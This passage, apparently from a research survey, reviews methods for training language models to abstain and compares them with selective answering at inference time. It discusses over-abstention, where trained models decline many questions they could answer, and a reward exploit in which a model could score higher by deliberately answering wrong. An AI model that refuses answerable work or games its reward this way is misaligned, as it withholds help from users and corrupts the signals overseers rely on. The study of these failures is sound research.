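KARL's rewards depend on whether a group contains a right answer. If it does, right answers earn +1, and abstentions and wrong answers earn −1. If it doesn't, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1. The first stage of training applies this rule to half the data and a binary reward to the other half, so that groups with only wrong answers and abstentions have no effect in the binary half. The second stage applies the KARL rule to all the data.

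Both parts of the first stage matter. With the binary reward alone, the model stopped abstaining altogether, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce and couldn't restore the behavior. With the KARL rule alone, the final model gave fewer right answers.

With the mixture, KARL avoided the early collapse at every batch size Gao and colleagues tried. On Natural Questions, Llama trained with KARL answered 42.7% correctly and 16.7% wrongly, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% after training with the ternary reward. KARL gave about 8 more right answers and 5 more wrong ones per hundred questions, which is an improvement only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 1.5 times the credit for a right one.

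KARL also sets a different standard for when to answer. If the model gets a question right 20% of the time, eight attempts will include at least one right answer 83% of the time. In those groups, an abstention earns no more than a wrong answer, so the reward gives the model no reason to abstain. KARL thus prevents the collapse partly by allowing answers that are likely to be wrong.

#### TIAR: a stronger signal with the same threshold

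*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ternary reward but afterward adjusts the advantage of abstentions by adding 1 − 2p̂, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers in the group that were right. This adds 0.5 when one attempted answer is right and three are wrong, and subtracts 0.5 when three are right and one is wrong.

The ordinary ternary advantage already changes sign at 50%, and this adjustment, which they present as a way to adapt the reward to a question's difficulty, changes sign at the same point. It therefore strengthens the signal without moving the threshold. In a group with only wrong answers and abstentions, it adds the full 1 point, which increases the pressure toward the abstention trap.

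The evidence for TIAR is also weak. TIAR had a better abstention score than the ternary reward on only 17 of the 31 parts of AbstentionBench, and each result comes from a single training run.

#### UCPO: separate comparisons

UCPO compares right and wrong answers only with each other, so abstentions don't affect their advantages. It then multiplies the advantage of a right answer by a factor γ to get the advantage of an abstention:

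γ = [P_w / (P_u + P_w)] × (1 − P_u) − [P_r / (P_r + P_w)] × P_u.

P_r, P_w and P_u are the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in the group. With two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, γ is about 0.42, so training encourages abstention. With two right, one wrong and five abstentions, γ is about −0.35, so training discourages it. UCPO also discards any group that doesn't contain both a right and a wrong answer.

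This removes the trap directly, because a group with only wrong answers and abstentions no longer counts toward training. But it also discards the questions the model got wrong on every attempt, which are the clearest evidence of what it doesn't know.

Averaged over five mathematics tests, UCPO raised the share of Llama's answers that were right from 19% to 28%, and it avoided the collapse that the larger fixed rewards had caused. But most answers on four of the five tests were still wrong, so even with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the model would have scored higher on those four by declining every question. On two general multiple-choice tests, a larger share of answers were right after training, but a score that also penalizes lost right answers fell slightly on average for both models.

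#### Do the repairs answer the theory?

None of the three comes with a proof that it prevents the collapse Che and colleagues describe. In all three, abstention still competes with answering during training. KARL changes the reward so that answering loses to abstention less often, which weakens one of the conditions for collapse, but groups without a right answer still push the model toward abstention. TIAR does not change the conditions for collapse.

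UCPO comes closest, because it pushes against abstention when a group contains too many abstentions. But this works only while the model still answers fairly often. If the model answers 1% of the time, fewer than 3 groups in 1,000 will contain the two answers UCPO needs. UCPO can therefore slow a collapse early on but could do little to reverse one.

A more direct test would make the trained models answer the questions they decline, as Che and colleagues did. Without that check, a high abstention rate on difficult problems could mean either that the models have collapsed into abstaining indiscriminately or that they are declining questions they would get wrong.

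### Rewarding accurate confidence

Che and colleagues propose taking the choice to abstain out of training altogether. The model answers every question and also gives a confidence c between 0 and 1. The reward is

αY + 1 − (Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of how well probabilities match outcomes. After training, the operator uses the confidence for selective answering.

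The separate reward for being right, α, is essential because without it the model can earn more by deliberately answering wrong. If the model has a 30% chance of being right and reports 30% confidence, its average reward without α is 0.79. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports zero confidence, its reward is 1. With α = 2, trying to answer correctly earns 1.39 on average, while the deliberate error still earns 1. Che and colleagues show that any α above 1 makes it worthwhile to answer more accurately.

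In the 1.5B model, this training raised coverage from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. The 7B model finished with 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. A small probe read the confidence from the model's hidden states, so these results do not show that the method works when the model states its confidence in words.

Che and colleagues credit Damani and colleagues (2025) with the closest earlier method, which also rewards correctness and uses the Brier score to train a model's reported confidence. Evidence on which approach is better is mixed. On MATH, Mohamadi and colleagues compared a model trained in this style with their own models, which were trained with penalties. The two approaches did equally well when the scoring didn't penalize errors, but the models trained with penalties scored higher whenever it did. The comparison used written confidence, which may explain part of the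 difference.

Another method bases the reward on agreement among the model's own answers. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) have the model write ten answers to each question and mark each one "sure" or "unsure". They then group answers with the same meaning. The model earns a reward for marking an answer "sure" if its group contains at least five of the ten answers, or "unsure" if the group is smaller. It earns a separate reward for a correct answer. At test time, "unsure" counts as an abstention.

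The method always requires an answer, so the model still practices answering when it is unsure. Like semantic entropy, the method can't catch a consistent mistake. If seven of the ten answers give the same false date, marking each of those seven "sure" earns the confidence reward. The separate reward for right answers encourages the model to find the correct date, but not to express doubt about the wrong one.

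On ParaRel, the dataset used for training, An and Xu's method scored lower than R-Tuning on their reliability measure, with 74.3 against 79.0 for Llama 3 8B and 76.6 against 82.7 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For Qwen, even a prompt with examples of expressing confidence scored higher than their method, at 80.2. But the measure gives no credit for learning to answer new questions, and Llama answered 59.4% of the questions correctly after reinforcement learning, compared with 40.5% after R-Tuning. The method's main advantage was on questions from other datasets.

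### Rewarding an explanation of what is missing

When a question is unanswerable, a model can identify what prevents an answer instead of only saying "I don't know". In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 3B to do this. One of their problems is to find the value of x² + y, with y left undefined. A useful response would point out that y is missing rather than ask for some other detail.

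They first fine-tuned the model on 4,600 examples of reasoning, answers and explanations, then used GRPO on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. A small language model checked whether each explanation matched a reference. Apart from 1 point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

| Type of question | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention that names what is missing | Other abstention |
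|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Unanswerable | – | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |

Suppose the model can't solve a problem and can't tell whether the problem is answerable. If it can't name anything missing, abstaining is worthwhile only when the chance that the problem is unanswerable exceeds 77%. If it can correctly name what would be missing, the threshold is 50%. The larger reward for an explanation thus encourages the model to examine the problem instead of declining it with a stock phrase.

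On a problem that clearly has an answer, however, a wrong guess earns 0 and an abstention loses a point. The reward therefore encourages the model to guess when it doesn't know the answer, whereas TruthRL's reward discourages this. A model handling both kinds of question would need a different rule for the answerable ones.

Liang and colleagues report that their model was competitive with the much larger DeepSeek R1 on unanswerable questions and kept strong accuracy on answerable ones. Their main test favored their model, because they built most of the test from the same parts of AbstentionBench as the fine-tuning examples, using the same procedure.

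## Does trained abstention hold up on new questions and after further changes?

Trained abstention often holds up poorly. Models trained to abstain usually still do so on new subjects, but they may also decline many questions they could answer. An unrelated request in the prompt can make them stop abstaining, and later fine-tuning on new facts can remove the behavior almost completely. Most of this evidence comes from small open models.

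### Does learning to decline carry over to other subjects?

The R-Tuning researchers call refusal a "meta-skill", meaning that a model that learns to decline on some tasks can also do so on others. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic. In *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, they compared 11 existing ways of deciding when to abstain, including fine-tuning on abstention messages. Most of these methods, and often the stronger ones, need a held-out set of questions with known answers for training or for choosing a cut-off. Feng and colleagues argue that this dependence makes the methods generalize less well to other areas of knowledge.

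The two claims are compatible because a model can choose which questions to decline better than chance on a new subject, but less well than it does on familiar questions. R-Tuning, for example, beat An and Xu's method on the dataset used for training but not on others. The objection applies beyond fine-tuning too, because a confidence cut-off chosen on one set of questions may not suit another.

### Questions about later versions of Minecraft

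A good test of transfer needs questions whose answers the model can't have learned and whose wording doesn't reveal this. In *DECLINECRAFT* (preprint, October 2026), Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro built such a test from the wiki of the video game Minecraft, whose developers regularly add new features.

The researchers saved 2,642 wiki pages as they stood on 31 March 2025, and the tested systems can search only these pages. The 700 answerable questions come from the saved pages. Another 300 questions are unanswerable because their answers come from 170 pages created after that date. A language model wrote each question as a short scenario based on the saved pages, followed by a question about one fact.

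In one scenario, a player asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The older pages describe leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, but the developers didn't add copper armor until July 2025, so the system should reply that it lacks the information. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor is "not a recognized item" and provides 0 points. Thakur and colleagues don't count this as abstention, because a model can't know what the developers added after its information ends.

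With the names of game items removed, a simple classifier that tried to spot the unanswerable questions from their phrasing had an AUROC of 0.57, only slightly better than chance. Some of the questions can be guessed, however. GPT-OSS 120B, whose knowledge ends in June 2024, scored 19.8% on them without any documents, probably by assuming that older game rules also apply to new items.

#### How the trained models did

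Three of the tested models were trained to abstain. Trust-Align 3B and 7B were trained with preference data to answer only from retrieved documents, and Abstain-R1 was trained with reinforcement learning to name what is missing. All three started from Qwen 2.5 chat models. Every model received five retrieved passages with each question and could also use its own knowledge. The two approximate figures are calculated from the reported accuracies.

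| Model | Correct abstention, unanswerable questions | Attempted, answerable questions | Accuracy, answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 35.7% | about 98% | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.0% | about 96% | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B with Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 75.9% | – |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |

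Trust-Align 3B abstained on unanswerable questions far more often than the model it was trained from, but it also declined more than half of the answerable ones. The gap between its abstention rates on unanswerable and answerable questions was 33 percentage points, the same as before training. In the 7B model, training reduced the gap from about 53 points to 32.

The answerable questions that Trust-Align 3B declined were only slightly harder than average. The original model scored 43.2% on them, compared with 49.1% on all answerable questions. The training therefore did little to help the model identify the questions it would get wrong.

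Thakur and colleagues point out that these models learned a different rule. Trust-Align trains a model to abstain whenever the retrieved documents don't state the answer, even if the model knows it, and Abstain-R1's training included no retrieved documents. The results show how the training carries over to a new setting, not how well it works on the task it was designed for.

The different rule can't explain most of Trust-Align's over-abstention, though. For 91% of the answerable questions, the five passages included the one the question came from. The rule therefore justifies declining about 9% of these questions, but both Trust-Align models declined more than 56%.

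Abstain-R1 did better, although much of its apparent gain comes from its prompt. With the same prompt, the original Qwen model abstained correctly on 75.7% of the unanswerable questions. Training raised that by 12 percentage points and reduced attempts on answerable questions by only about 3 points.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that abstention training moves a model along the existing trade-off between abstaining and answering. They base this on a comparison with the best result from any other model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched Abstain-R1's 87.7% abstention rate on unanswerable questions while attempting more of the answerable ones. With the same prompt, however, Abstain-R1 was better than its starting model at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

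### What happens when the retrieved documents change?

The documents in the prompt also affect abstention in models without such training. Thakur and colleagues tested 27 of these models, some with reasoning switched both on and off. Average correct abstention was 17.1% without documents and 56.4% with five passages. When the models could request up to two more rounds of searching, correct abstention fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose by less than a percentage point.

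One question was about the Sulfur Cube, a creature added after the cut-off. With five passages, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained. After more searching, it found a page about the older Magma Cube and treated the two as the same creature. A closely related document can evidently make a model less likely to abstain when the answer is missing.

Irrelevant documents can have the opposite effect. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen 2.5 7B factual questions without documents to find out which answers it knew. They then trained it in several ways and tested it with different documents in the prompt.

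One version used R-Tuning, with no documents in the training prompts. Another used in-context fine-tuning, which here kept the same kind of targets but added irrelevant documents to the training prompts. The table shows the results for both, with the last two columns calculated from the reported rates.

| Documents in the prompt | Training | Known questions declined | Unknown questions declined | Right answers, all questions |
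|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0% | 5% | 40% |
| None | R-Tuning | 11% | 28% | 32% |
| None | In-context fine-tuning | 4% | 17% | 40% |
| Ten irrelevant | None | 36% | 37% | 11% |
| Ten irrelevant | R-Tuning | 68% | 76% | 8% |
| Ten irrelevant | In-context fine-tuning | 27% | 58% | 33% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | None | 0% | 0% | 86% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | R-Tuning | 7% | 7% | 79% |
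| One relevant, nine irrelevant | In-context fine-tuning | 17% | 29% | 64% |

Without documents, the model trained with R-Tuning declined unknown questions more than twice as often as known ones. With ten irrelevant documents, it declined most questions of both kinds. It had learned to abstain when its confidence was low, and the documents seem to have lowered its confidence on nearly all questions.

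Training with irrelevant documents made the model much better at ignoring them. When given such documents, it gave three times as many right answers as the original model, and its abstentions matched its knowledge far better. But it was also more likely to ignore a useful document. When one of the ten documents contained the answer, it answered correctly 64% of the time, compared with 86% for the original model.

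Zhou and colleagues report a smaller loss in overall accuracy, from 86% to 79%. Their measure counts declining a question as correct if the model doesn't know the answer itself, even when a document in the prompt supplies it. Such an abstention is a failure for someone using a search-based system.

### Does the training survive new wording?

Cheng and colleagues showed that a developer can train a model to adjust its caution to a confidence level in the prompt. Moon tested whether OLMo 3 7B, trained in a similar way, would also follow levels it hadn't seen. OLMo 3 7B was one of the models that had largely failed to follow thresholds stated in the prompt.

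Moon fine-tuned the model on 2,276 TriviaQA questions, with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 stated in the prompt. It was trained to answer if its calibrated P(True) score was above the threshold and to abstain otherwise. When the prompt stated no scoring rule or told the model never to abstain, it was trained to always answer.

The trained model answered 31% of the test questions at the familiar threshold of 0.5. It should have answered more at 0.3, a lower threshold it hadn't seen, but it answered only 17%. It answered 4% at 0.6, 1% at 0.75 and 0% at 0.9. At 0.75, it declined about 94% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly with a calibrated score above the threshold.

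The training data may explain part of this failure. The model was trained on only two thresholds, so it had little opportunity to learn how the number should affect its decisions. At one of them, 0.9, the target was an answer for only 3.3% of the questions, so the model learned little more from those examples than to abstain.

#### A request for brevity undoes the abstention

Moon then added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words." before each question. At a threshold of 0.75, coverage rose from 1% to between 93% and 94%. The request doesn't change the scoring rule or the model's chance of being right, so it shouldn't have affected whether the model answered.

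Moon also stated the rule as point penalties equivalent to thresholds between 0.5 and 0.8. With this wording, the model answered 32% to 42% of the questions and was no more cautious when the penalty was higher. It had apparently learned to abstain based more on the phrasing of the training prompts than on the rule they expressed.

Moon also found that the model was better at choosing which questions to answer than a rule based on the questions' surface features, but no better than a rule based on how often other models got them right. A copy trained on another model's labels did equally well. The model therefore seems to have learned which questions are generally hard, but not much about its own particular gaps.

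#### More thresholds, and a different model

A second version trained on four thresholds, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, was more consistent. It answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. The share of questions it declined at one threshold but answered at a higher one was 0.1%, compared with 14.6% for the version trained on two thresholds. At 0.4 and 0.6, which it was not trained on, it scored about 8 and 5 points per hundred questions, while declining every question would score zero.

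This version still failed a test that Moon had set before the run. The test required the model's decisions at an unseen threshold to match the training rule for that threshold better than the rule for a neighboring training threshold, and they never did. At 0.75, the model again scored no better than declining every question, and the request for brevity again raised coverage to 93%. Moon trained only one copy, and used 50% more examples than before, so the improvement may have come partly from the extra training.

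Training on the original two thresholds worked better for Qwen 2.5 7B than for OLMo 3. At the unseen threshold of 0.75, Qwen's score rose from −5.4 to 8.8 points per hundred questions. Its own labels also led to better choices than another model's labels did, so it had probably learned something about its own knowledge. In Qwen's training data, the target at the 0.9 threshold was an answer for 29% of the questions, which may have given it a clearer training signal than OLMo 3 received. This result comes from one training run and 500 questions, but it shows that not every model fails as OLMo 3 did.

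### Can learning new facts erase abstention?

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found in *SEAT* that fine-tuning a chat model on new facts, as a company might do with its own records, can make it answer questions it used to sensibly decline. They asked Llama 3 8B Instruct whose death Kevin Farrell announced on 21 April 2025. The answer is Pope Francis, but the model had been trained before then, and it replied that it wasn't aware of any such announcement. After ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated fictional facts, it answered, "The death of a 14-year-old boy."

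The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on three sets of new facts. PISTOL and TOFU are fictional, and the third set covers news from the first half of 2025. They then asked questions that neither model could be expected to answer, and human judges decided whether each response acknowledged not knowing the answer. The table shows how often responses did so.

| Method | Llama, PISTOL | Llama, TOFU | Llama, news | Qwen, PISTOL | Qwen, TOFU | Qwen, news |
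|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LoRA | 0% | 13% | 0% | 5% | 15% | 6% |
| R-Tuning | 1% | 2% | 0% | 5% | 19% | 7% |
| Experience replay | 81% | 49% | 65% | 64% | 73% | 78% |
| SEAT | 95% | 98% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, barely protected abstention. Experience replay, which mixes other data into the training, preserved much more of it. SEAT, the researchers' own method, preserved nearly all of it. SEAT's reported gains over the best alternative, 18% to 101%, are relative. The largest is a rise from 49% to 98%.

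#### The proposed cause

Shen and colleagues attribute the loss to drift in the model's hidden states. Before fine-tuning, questions about familiar and fictional facts produced clearly separate groups of hidden states in Llama. After fine-tuning on PISTOL, the groups overlapped, even for TOFU questions the model had never seen. If later computations treat these questions as familiar, the model will answer them.

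They support this account with an inequality:

|A_after − A_before| ≤ L × ‖W‖ × average ‖h_after − h_before‖.

Here A is the model's average tendency to abstain on unknown questions, and h is its final hidden state for each of those questions. W is the matrix that converts h into scores for possible next tokens, and L limits how sharply the tendency to abstain can change with those scores. If the hidden states for unknown questions barely change, the tendency to abstain can't change much either.

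The inequality doesn't show that drift causes the loss of abstention, because hidden states could move a long way without affecting it. Training only on examples that give an answer may also contribute, simply by teaching the model to always answer. The experiments don't separate this effect from a loss of the distinction between known and unknown facts.

#### Protecting abstention during fine-tuning

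SEAT makes two changes to ordinary fine-tuning. It freezes a randomly chosen 80% of the model's weights, which limits how far the hidden states can drift. It also makes a copy of each training example in which an invented name replaces the person or thing that the fact is about. The training then minimizes

loss on the new facts + γ × KL(original model ‖ fine-tuned model),

where the KL term measures how much the two models' predictions differ on the examples with invented names, and γ sets its weight. If the model is learning where one author was born, for instance, the penalty discourages it from also supplying a birthplace for an author who doesn't exist.

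The method needs no examples of "I don't know", because the fine-tuned model learns from the original model's responses to the invented names. The method can therefore preserve only the abstention that the original model already had.

Both changes helped. After fine-tuning Llama on PISTOL, abstention was 63% with the penalty alone, 81% with the frozen weights alone and 95% with both. Freezing the weights most important for abstention worked better than freezing a random set, at 91%, but the choice of weights made almost no difference with the penalty added.

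Models trained with SEAT still reproduced the new facts almost perfectly, and their average recall on questions about familiar facts was 99%, so SEAT hadn't taught them to decline everything. They also abstained on 91% to 96% of questions from whichever fictional dataset they hadn't trained on.

These tests use questions about fictional subjects or about facts that no model of that age could know. They don't show whether SEAT also preserves abstention on ordinary questions that the model tends to get wrong, which are harder to recognize. Shen and colleagues also tested only the abstention that Llama's and Qwen's developers had built into their chat models, not whether a model trained to abstain through R-Tuning or a ternary reward would lose that ability in the same way.

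## On equal terms, does training beat deciding at inference time?

When two methods answer the same share of questions, training a model to abstain has no consistent advantage over letting it answer everything and then withholding the doubtful answers. Reinforcement learning can lower risk, but in the most direct comparison it did so by improving the answers, and training for accuracy alone helped about as much. The main evidence in favor of training to abstain comes from mathematics problems with heavy penalties for errors. Most of these experiments use open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

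### Splitting risk into two parts

Selective answering withholds answers that score below a cut-off. Zhang and colleagues could adjust that cut-off until selective answering had the same coverage as a model trained to abstain, then compare the risk of the two methods.

They also worked out where a difference in risk comes from. Suppose the original model answers N questions and gets W of them wrong. A method then answers a share c of the questions and declines the rest. Let K be the number of wrong answers it corrects, minus the number of right answers it spoils. Let A be the number of declined questions that the original model got wrong. The errors that remain number W − K − A, so

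risk = (W − K − A) / (cN).

With r₀ = W/N for the original error rate, this becomes

risk = r₀/c − G_ans − [(1 − c)/c] × G_dis.

G_ans = K/(cN) measures answering ability. G_dis = A/[(1 − c)N], the share of declined questions that the original model got wrong, measures distinguishing ability. Two methods that start from the same model and have the same coverage c also have the same r₀, so any difference in their risk must come from G_ans or G_dis.

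Suppose the original model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. The trained model declines 20 questions, 16 of which the original model got wrong, and corrects a net 5 errors among the other 80. That leaves 40 − 16 − 5 = 19 errors in 80 answers, a risk of 23.75%. In the formula, r₀/c is 50%, G_ans is 6.25% and G_dis is 80%, so the risk is 50 − 6.25 − 0.25 × 80 = 23.75%.

Selective answering leaves the answers unchanged, so its G_ans is zero. If it declined 20 questions equally well, 24 errors would remain in 80 answers, a risk of 30%. The whole 6.25-point gap would then come from better answers.

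The formula is exact, but it scores abstentions against the original model's mistakes. If training teaches a model the answer to a question and the model still abstains, G_dis counts this as a good abstention.

### Why TruthRL had a lower risk

Zhang and colleagues applied the formula to TruthRL, the reinforcement-learning method with a ternary reward. They used Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which reasons at length before answering. The questions came from Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, with no documents in the prompt. They trained each model separately on each dataset, which produced nine trained models.

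Of the questions TruthRL declined, the original model had gotten 84.29% wrong on average. For selective answering, the figure was 84.64% with semantic entropy, 74.84% with P(True) and 59.47% with log-probability. TruthRL was much better at choosing which questions to decline than log-probability, the simplest estimator, but no better than semantic entropy. Its answers also improved in all nine settings, which lowered risk by 5.07 points on average.

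On TriviaQA, for example, TruthRL and semantic entropy each answered 72.7% of the questions with Qwen 2.5. TruthRL's risk was 16.2%, compared with 22.1% for semantic entropy. Better answers lowered TruthRL's risk by 6.1 points relative to semantic entropy, while slightly worse choices about which questions to decline raised it by 0.2 points.

The averages don't show that the effect of distinguishing ability (G_dis) on risk depends on coverage. One extra point of G_dis lowers risk by 4 points at 20% coverage but by 0.1 points at 90%. On PopQA with Qwen3, semantic entropy and TruthRL both answered about 20% of the questions. Semantic entropy had the lower risk, 28.5% compared with 31.5%, because its 1-point lead in G_dis outweighed TruthRL's better answers.

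Adjusting for coverage doesn't change the overall conclusion, however. TruthRL's mean risk was 4.4 points lower than that of semantic entropy. Better answers lowered it by 5.0 points, and less accurate abstention raised it by 0.7. According to Zhang and colleagues, Leo Feng and others found in 2023 that apparent gains from teaching classifiers to reject cases could similarly come from a better classifier.

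### Train for accuracy, then select

If TruthRL's advantage comes from better answers, a developer might get the same advantage without rewarding abstention. Zhang and colleagues tested this with TAPS ("Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select"). TAPS first trains the model by reinforcement learning with a binary reward, then uses a confidence estimator to select which of the trained model's answers to release.

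The table shows mean risk over the nine settings. Each row uses the coverage of the trained method named in the first column. The numbers after TruthRL are the rewards for abstaining.

| Trained method | Its own risk | Original model, semantic entropy | Original model, probe | TAPS, semantic entropy | TAPS, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98% | 23.61% | 24.77% | 22.83% | 20.86% |
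| TruthRL, 0.5 | 28.08% | 31.40% | 31.46% | 27.46% | 25.95% |
| TruthRL, 0 | 26.93% | 31.29% | 31.46% | 27.39% | 26.04% |
| TruthRL, −0.5 | 27.33% | 30.97% | 31.18% | 26.97% | 25.88% |
| UCPO | 31.96% | 24.63% | 26.14% | 25.53% | 22.55% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than selective answering on a model with no extra training. With semantic entropy, selective answering had a lower risk than R-Tuning in all nine settings and than UCPO in eight. This is consistent with the earlier evidence that R-Tuning beats an abstention prompt, because a prompt is a much weaker baseline.

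The version of R-Tuning in this test may also have been at a disadvantage because it trains the model on correct answers the model didn't know, which Gekhman and colleagues found can lower accuracy on other questions. UCPO's developers trained it on mathematics, so its results on short factual questions may not reflect how well it does on mathematics.

#### Where TruthRL still wins

TAPS with a probe had a lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.49 points lower on average across all 27. But this lead comes entirely from Qwen3, where TAPS won all nine comparisons by an average of 5.05 points. On Qwen 2.5 and Llama, TruthRL won 10 of 18 comparisons, and its mean risk was 0.30 points lower. For instance, TruthRL beat TAPS at all three rewards on TriviaQA with Qwen 2.5.

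The 27 comparisons also provide less evidence than 27 independent ones would, because they are nine settings with three rewards each, and changing the reward made little difference to TruthRL's coverage in most settings. The results support the claim that TAPS is about as good as TruthRL on ordinary chat models. The evidence for its advantage on reasoning models comes only from Qwen3 8B.

#### Better answers, weaker confidence signals

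Accuracy training raised the share of right answers by 2.4 to 5.9 points. When the same share of questions was answered, it lowered the error rate among those answers in 81 of 90 comparisons, by 3.55 points on average. It also weakened some confidence estimators, especially for Llama, where the AUROC of log-probability, P(True) and semantic entropy often fell substantially.

Accuracy training can make selective answering with semantic entropy much riskier at low coverage. On Natural Questions, Qwen 2.5 trained with UCPO answered only 14.7% of questions. At that coverage, accuracy training raised the risk with semantic entropy from 19.8% to 36.9%. With a probe instead of semantic entropy, accuracy training lowered the risk from 28.2% to 23.8%. Zhang and colleagues fitted a new probe after training, so the probe could adapt to the model's changed hidden states.

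Grading errors probably don't explain TAPS's results. The language model that graded the test answers agreed with human labels on 91% of 300 responses, and in 25 of the 27 disagreements it had marked a correct answer wrong. A more important limit is that each model and probe was trained on the same dataset that supplied the test questions, so the experiment doesn't show how TAPS would perform on a new subject.

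A developer can also combine the two approaches by adding a probe to a TruthRL model. In a test with Qwen3, this combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage on Natural Questions and PopQA, while TAPS did better at higher coverage. The probe can withhold more of TruthRL's answers but can't supply answers to questions TruthRL has declined.

### Training the confidence estimate

A developer can also train the estimator. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict whether they knew an answer. Moon cites *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) as later work in which fine-tuning taught models to state calibrated confidence. This training improves the information used to decide whether to abstain, but the developer still needs a separate rule for making that decision.

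Training a model to state its confidence doesn't always work. When Moon trained three copies of OLMo 3 7B to do this, two of them stated 29% confidence for about 99% of their answers. Qwen 2.5 7B learned to vary its confidence. With a 3-point penalty for errors, releasing only the answers it rated above 75% scored 7.4 points per hundred questions. A copy trained to decide for itself whether to answer scored 8.8. The scores were close, but Moon trained only one copy for each approach.

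Terven and colleagues tested a trained estimator, which they call a learned selector, against reinforcement learning on Qwen3 14B. They had the original model write four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, then built the selector by using LoRA to train a second set of weights to judge whether each answer was right. They calibrated its scores on a separate set of 500 questions. The original model still wrote the answers, and the system released one only if the selector's score exceeded the stated threshold.

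The four reinforcement-learning versions were trained to answer or reply "IDK" at thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. Two were trained on each question at one threshold, with rewards compared in groups of four or eight responses. The third was trained on each question at all three thresholds. The fourth had the same prompts as the third, but its reward always used a threshold of 0.75.

The test used new thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. A right answer earned 1 minus the threshold, a wrong answer lost points equal to the threshold, and abstaining earned 0. The table shows points per hundred questions, averaged over the two thresholds and, for each trained method, over three training runs.

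| Method | TriviaQA score | Coverage | Risk | NQ-Open score | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt | −14.12 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −27.86 | 57.1% | 74.1% |
| RL, one threshold, groups of four | −0.94 | 27.5% | 28.7% | −3.81 | 12.8% | 55.6% |
| RL, one threshold, groups of eight | −0.12 | 31.0% | 25.7% | −3.56 | 12.5% | 54.1% |
| RL, all thresholds | 0.91 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −2.25 | 10.0% | 48.5% |
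| RL, all thresholds, fixed reward | −2.67 | 46.3% | 31.0% | −7.69 | 23.4% | 58.5% |
| P(True), uncalibrated | −7.52 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −22.94 | 50.7% | 70.4% |
| P(True), calibrated | 2.42 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −3.08 | 10.7% | 63.6% |
| Learned selector | 4.25 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −1.20 | 9.5% | 43.0% |

On TriviaQA, the selector released more answers than calibrated P(True), and fewer of them were wrong. It led by 1.83 points (99% confidence interval 1.04 to 2.59). At the 0.65 threshold, each method released about 40% of answers, but 23.0% of those released by P(True) were wrong, compared with 16.2% for the selector. Both methods chose from the same answers, so the difference at this threshold comes from better selection.

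The extra labels alone don't explain the improvement. Terven and colleagues also used the 8,000 labeled answers to adjust the original P(True) score, but the result hardly changed. The selector had learned to recognize signs of a wrong answer that P(True) didn't capture.

#### Why reinforcement learning scored lower

The best reinforcement-learning version had higher coverage and slightly lower risk than calibrated P(True), but it earned fewer points because its coverage fell by only 2 percentage points when the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85. About 78% of its answers were right, enough to earn points at the lower threshold but not at the higher one. P(True) released 40% of its answers at the lower threshold and only two out of 2,000 at the higher one.

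Part of the difficulty may come from how the training compares responses. If every response in a group is an answer, raising the threshold lowers all their rewards by the same amount. Their advantages don't change, so the model learns nothing about the threshold from that group.

These results don't rule out that reinforcement learning could do better. Each run used only 504 questions, and the effects of the training choices varied from run to run. The confidence intervals for all three comparisons between the versions included zero.

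#### The failure on a second dataset

No method beat always abstaining on NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions, when results were averaged over the two thresholds. The selector came closest, and it still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.65 for P(True). But Terven and colleagues had calibrated every estimator on TriviaQA, and a score that indicates an 85% chance of being right on one dataset may indicate much less on another.

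Strict grading may explain part of the failure. A human reviewer, working from labels proposed by ChatGPT, found that the automatic grader had rejected 19 acceptable answers in a sample of 75 NQ-Open responses. Correcting the grades of the reviewed answers raised the selector's score from −1.20 to −0.40 (95% confidence interval −1.52 to 0.64). After this partial correction, it is unclear whether the selector is better or worse than always abstaining.

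### A threshold outside the model

Moon's small open models barely responded to a threshold in the prompt, so Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model. Moon prompted the model to answer every question. The system then measured P(True), converted it into a calibrated probability, and released the answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold.

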